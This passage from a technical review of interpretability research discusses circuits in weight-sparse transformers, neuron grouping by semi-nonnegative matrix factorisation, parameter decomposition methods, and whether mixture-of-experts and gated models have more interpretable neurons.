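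At any given level of task performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a sparse circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model couldn't easily replace it. However, size here mainly means the number of edges, and nearly every possible weight in a dense model is nonzero, so ten neurons that read from ten coordinates have about 100 edges. Part of the difference may come from fewer connections per neuron rather than fewer neurons.

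### A circuit for closing quotation marks

In one task, a string opens with a single or double quotation mark and the model has to close it with the same kind. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in three steps:

- In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, so the last token of the string attends to the opening mark.
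- The head copies the second signal from the opening mark, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The circuit's two neurons and two coordinates inside the head have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think a researcher could find such a circuit just by following the connections, without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main coordinates have 283 connections.

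The bracket circuit allowed a stronger test of the researchers' understanding. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. The average falls as the list gets longer, so they predicted that a long nested list would make the model close one bracket instead of two. This happened in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

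Not all nodes in weight-sparse transformers are monosemantic, and circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts across nodes that also have other functions. The individual connections may be easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70M.

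### The price of sparse weights

Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

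They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. Training included mixed runs, in which one model computed the early layers and the other computed the rest, and penalised differences from the dense model's predictions.

The researchers then gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the coordinate for quotation mark type to its value for single quotation marks, and they used a bridge to translate this change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar test, meant to make the dense model predict a colon instead of a new line, had a weaker effect.

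These tests suggest that the dense model uses a direction corresponding to the sparse model's coordinate, but they don't show that the two models compute it in the same way. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's coordinates, so this approach brings back a learned dictionary.

### Groups of neurons as nodes

ADAG groups neurons after a search has selected them for a task. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found groups in advance with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They recorded the activations of one layer's neurons in a matrix A, with one column per token, and approximated it as a product:

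A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z defines a group by giving the weight of every neuron in it. Each column of Y gives the strength of every group at one token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method can add groups but can't subtract them. The entries of Z can be negative because neurons can have negative activations. An algorithm improves Z and Y in turn and keeps only the largest weights in each group.

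Suppose one neuron responds to every day of the week, a second only to Monday and a third only to Sunday. Their activations are (2, 2, 0) for "Monday" and (2, 0, 2) for "Sunday". The groups (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), each multiplied by a strength of 2, reproduce these activations, and the first neuron belongs to both groups.

Shafran and colleagues compared SNMF with SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described the concept each unit represented, then wrote new sentences with and without that concept. Over 75% of the SNMF groups matched the sentences with the concept better than those without it. SNMF did about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs trained on the same data as SNMF with as many features as SNMF had groups.

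The researchers then amplified each unit while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model judged how fluent the text was and how well it expressed the concept. SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a method that used labelled examples of each concept.

The comparison with the public SAEs may favour SNMF because its 100 groups have to cover common patterns, while a random feature from a dictionary of many thousands may be rare and narrow. The SAEs with only 100 features avoid this problem, but researchers normally use far more features.

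The groups also show how neurons can combine. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified the neurons shared by all seven weekday groups and, separately, the neurons found in only one group. The table shows the resulting changes in the logits for the names of the days.

| Neurons amplified | Logit of the matching day | Logits of the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven groups | +4.7 to +6.0 (all days) | – |
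| Only in the Tuesday group | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in the Thursday group | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in the Sunday group | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared neurons promote weekdays in general, and the others select a particular day. This division makes the neurons easier to understand but complicates a search, because ablating the whole Tuesday group would also remove neurons used for all the other days. It might be better to treat the shared neurons as a separate node.

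Shafran and colleagues didn't search for circuits, so it isn't clear how many groups a circuit would need. They used fewer than 500 groups, and Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons with SAEs at large scale remain limited.

Arora and colleagues describe SNMF as free of reconstruction error. This is true if a search uses the groups only to decide which of the original neurons to ablate together. If the search replaces the activations with ZY, it introduces error, because 100 groups can't exactly reproduce the activations of Llama's 14,336 neurons per layer.

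### Splitting the weights

Neurons are one way to divide up an MLP's weights, since each neuron has its own input and output weights. Parameter decomposition looks for a better division. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Piece c reads the direction V_c and writes the direction U_c. In an MLP's first matrix, dividing by neuron is the special case in which each U_c points along one neuron's axis. The method also allows other directions, so a single piece can involve several neurons or, in an attention layer, several heads. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

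The aim is to find pieces such that each input needs only a few. A second network estimates the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. The loss penalises high importance values and changes in the model's output.

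Using random strengths is stricter than learning one fixed mask. Suppose neuron A raises a logit by 2 and neuron B lowers it by 2. A fixed mask could drop both without changing the output. With random strengths, one would often be stronger than the other, which would change the logit, so the method has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method only on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted it to text by letting a piece's importance depend on context, since the same word can matter more at one point in a sentence than at another.

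*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random strengths rarely include the most harmful combinations, so VPD also searches for those combinations and trains against them. Researchers at Goodfire applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the largest model this line of work has decomposed as a whole. VPD found 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered at a typical token.

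The table shows how well these pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

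The important pieces therefore leave out much of what the model learned late in training. The result also depends on how hard the researchers search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but little of the original behaviour can be left at 160 steps.

VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to imitate each layer. Training both methods on matching objectives removed this advantage, although VPD still did better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. Some of VPD's pieces also seemed to play two unrelated roles, depending on the sign of their input, like gated neurons.

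The clearest gain is in attention, which transcoders leave largely unexplained. Most pieces of the attention weights span several heads. For example, one piece of the query weights responds to some linking verbs, such as forms of "be". Together with a piece of the key weights, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. A search over whole heads couldn't isolate this operation.

In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say the approach is now more or less ready for larger models. The model they decomposed is about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, where researchers can already search for neuron circuits without training anything.

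### Are newer models already moving towards sparser neurons?

Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary changes in model design, such as gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts routing, may be making neurons better units without any special training.

Routing makes activity sparser by design. If a router picks 8 of 128 equally large experts, 94% of the layer's neurons are off. But *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) points out that ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't enforce sparsity inside the chosen experts, and it proposes a design that does. Even a neuron that is usually off can have several meanings.

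Herbst, Lee and Wermter tested this more directly in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They used probes limited to a few neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense MLPs. The gap widened with sparser routing, as the conjecture predicts. The earlier result on word pairs in Gemma 4 also supports the conjecture.

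In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models seem roughly similar. Preliminary audits of the dense model Qwen3-32B, which counted positive and negative activations separately, suggested that about 90% of its units have one main job. The two findings may be compatible. Cammarata's estimate gives most weight to strong activations and allows a job to have related offshoots. If nearly all dense neurons pass such a test, experts have little room to do better.

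Other studies show that neurons in newer models can be sparse or readable, but they don't show that the architecture is the reason. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One of their examples comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with gated MLPs.

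The evidence about gating is even weaker. Cammarata contrasts the recent audits with a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the models and tools have changed since then. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B also showed that a neuron circuit can be small without gates.

Cammarata's experiments on image models isolate the effect of architecture better because model size and training data stayed the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture. But those changes came from efforts to help deep layers learn, so they don't test gating or routing in language models.

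None of these studies measures whether gating or routing makes circuits smaller. A direct test would be to train two language models, one with gates and one without, on the same data to the same loss, and compare the sizes of their neuron circuits on the same tasks.
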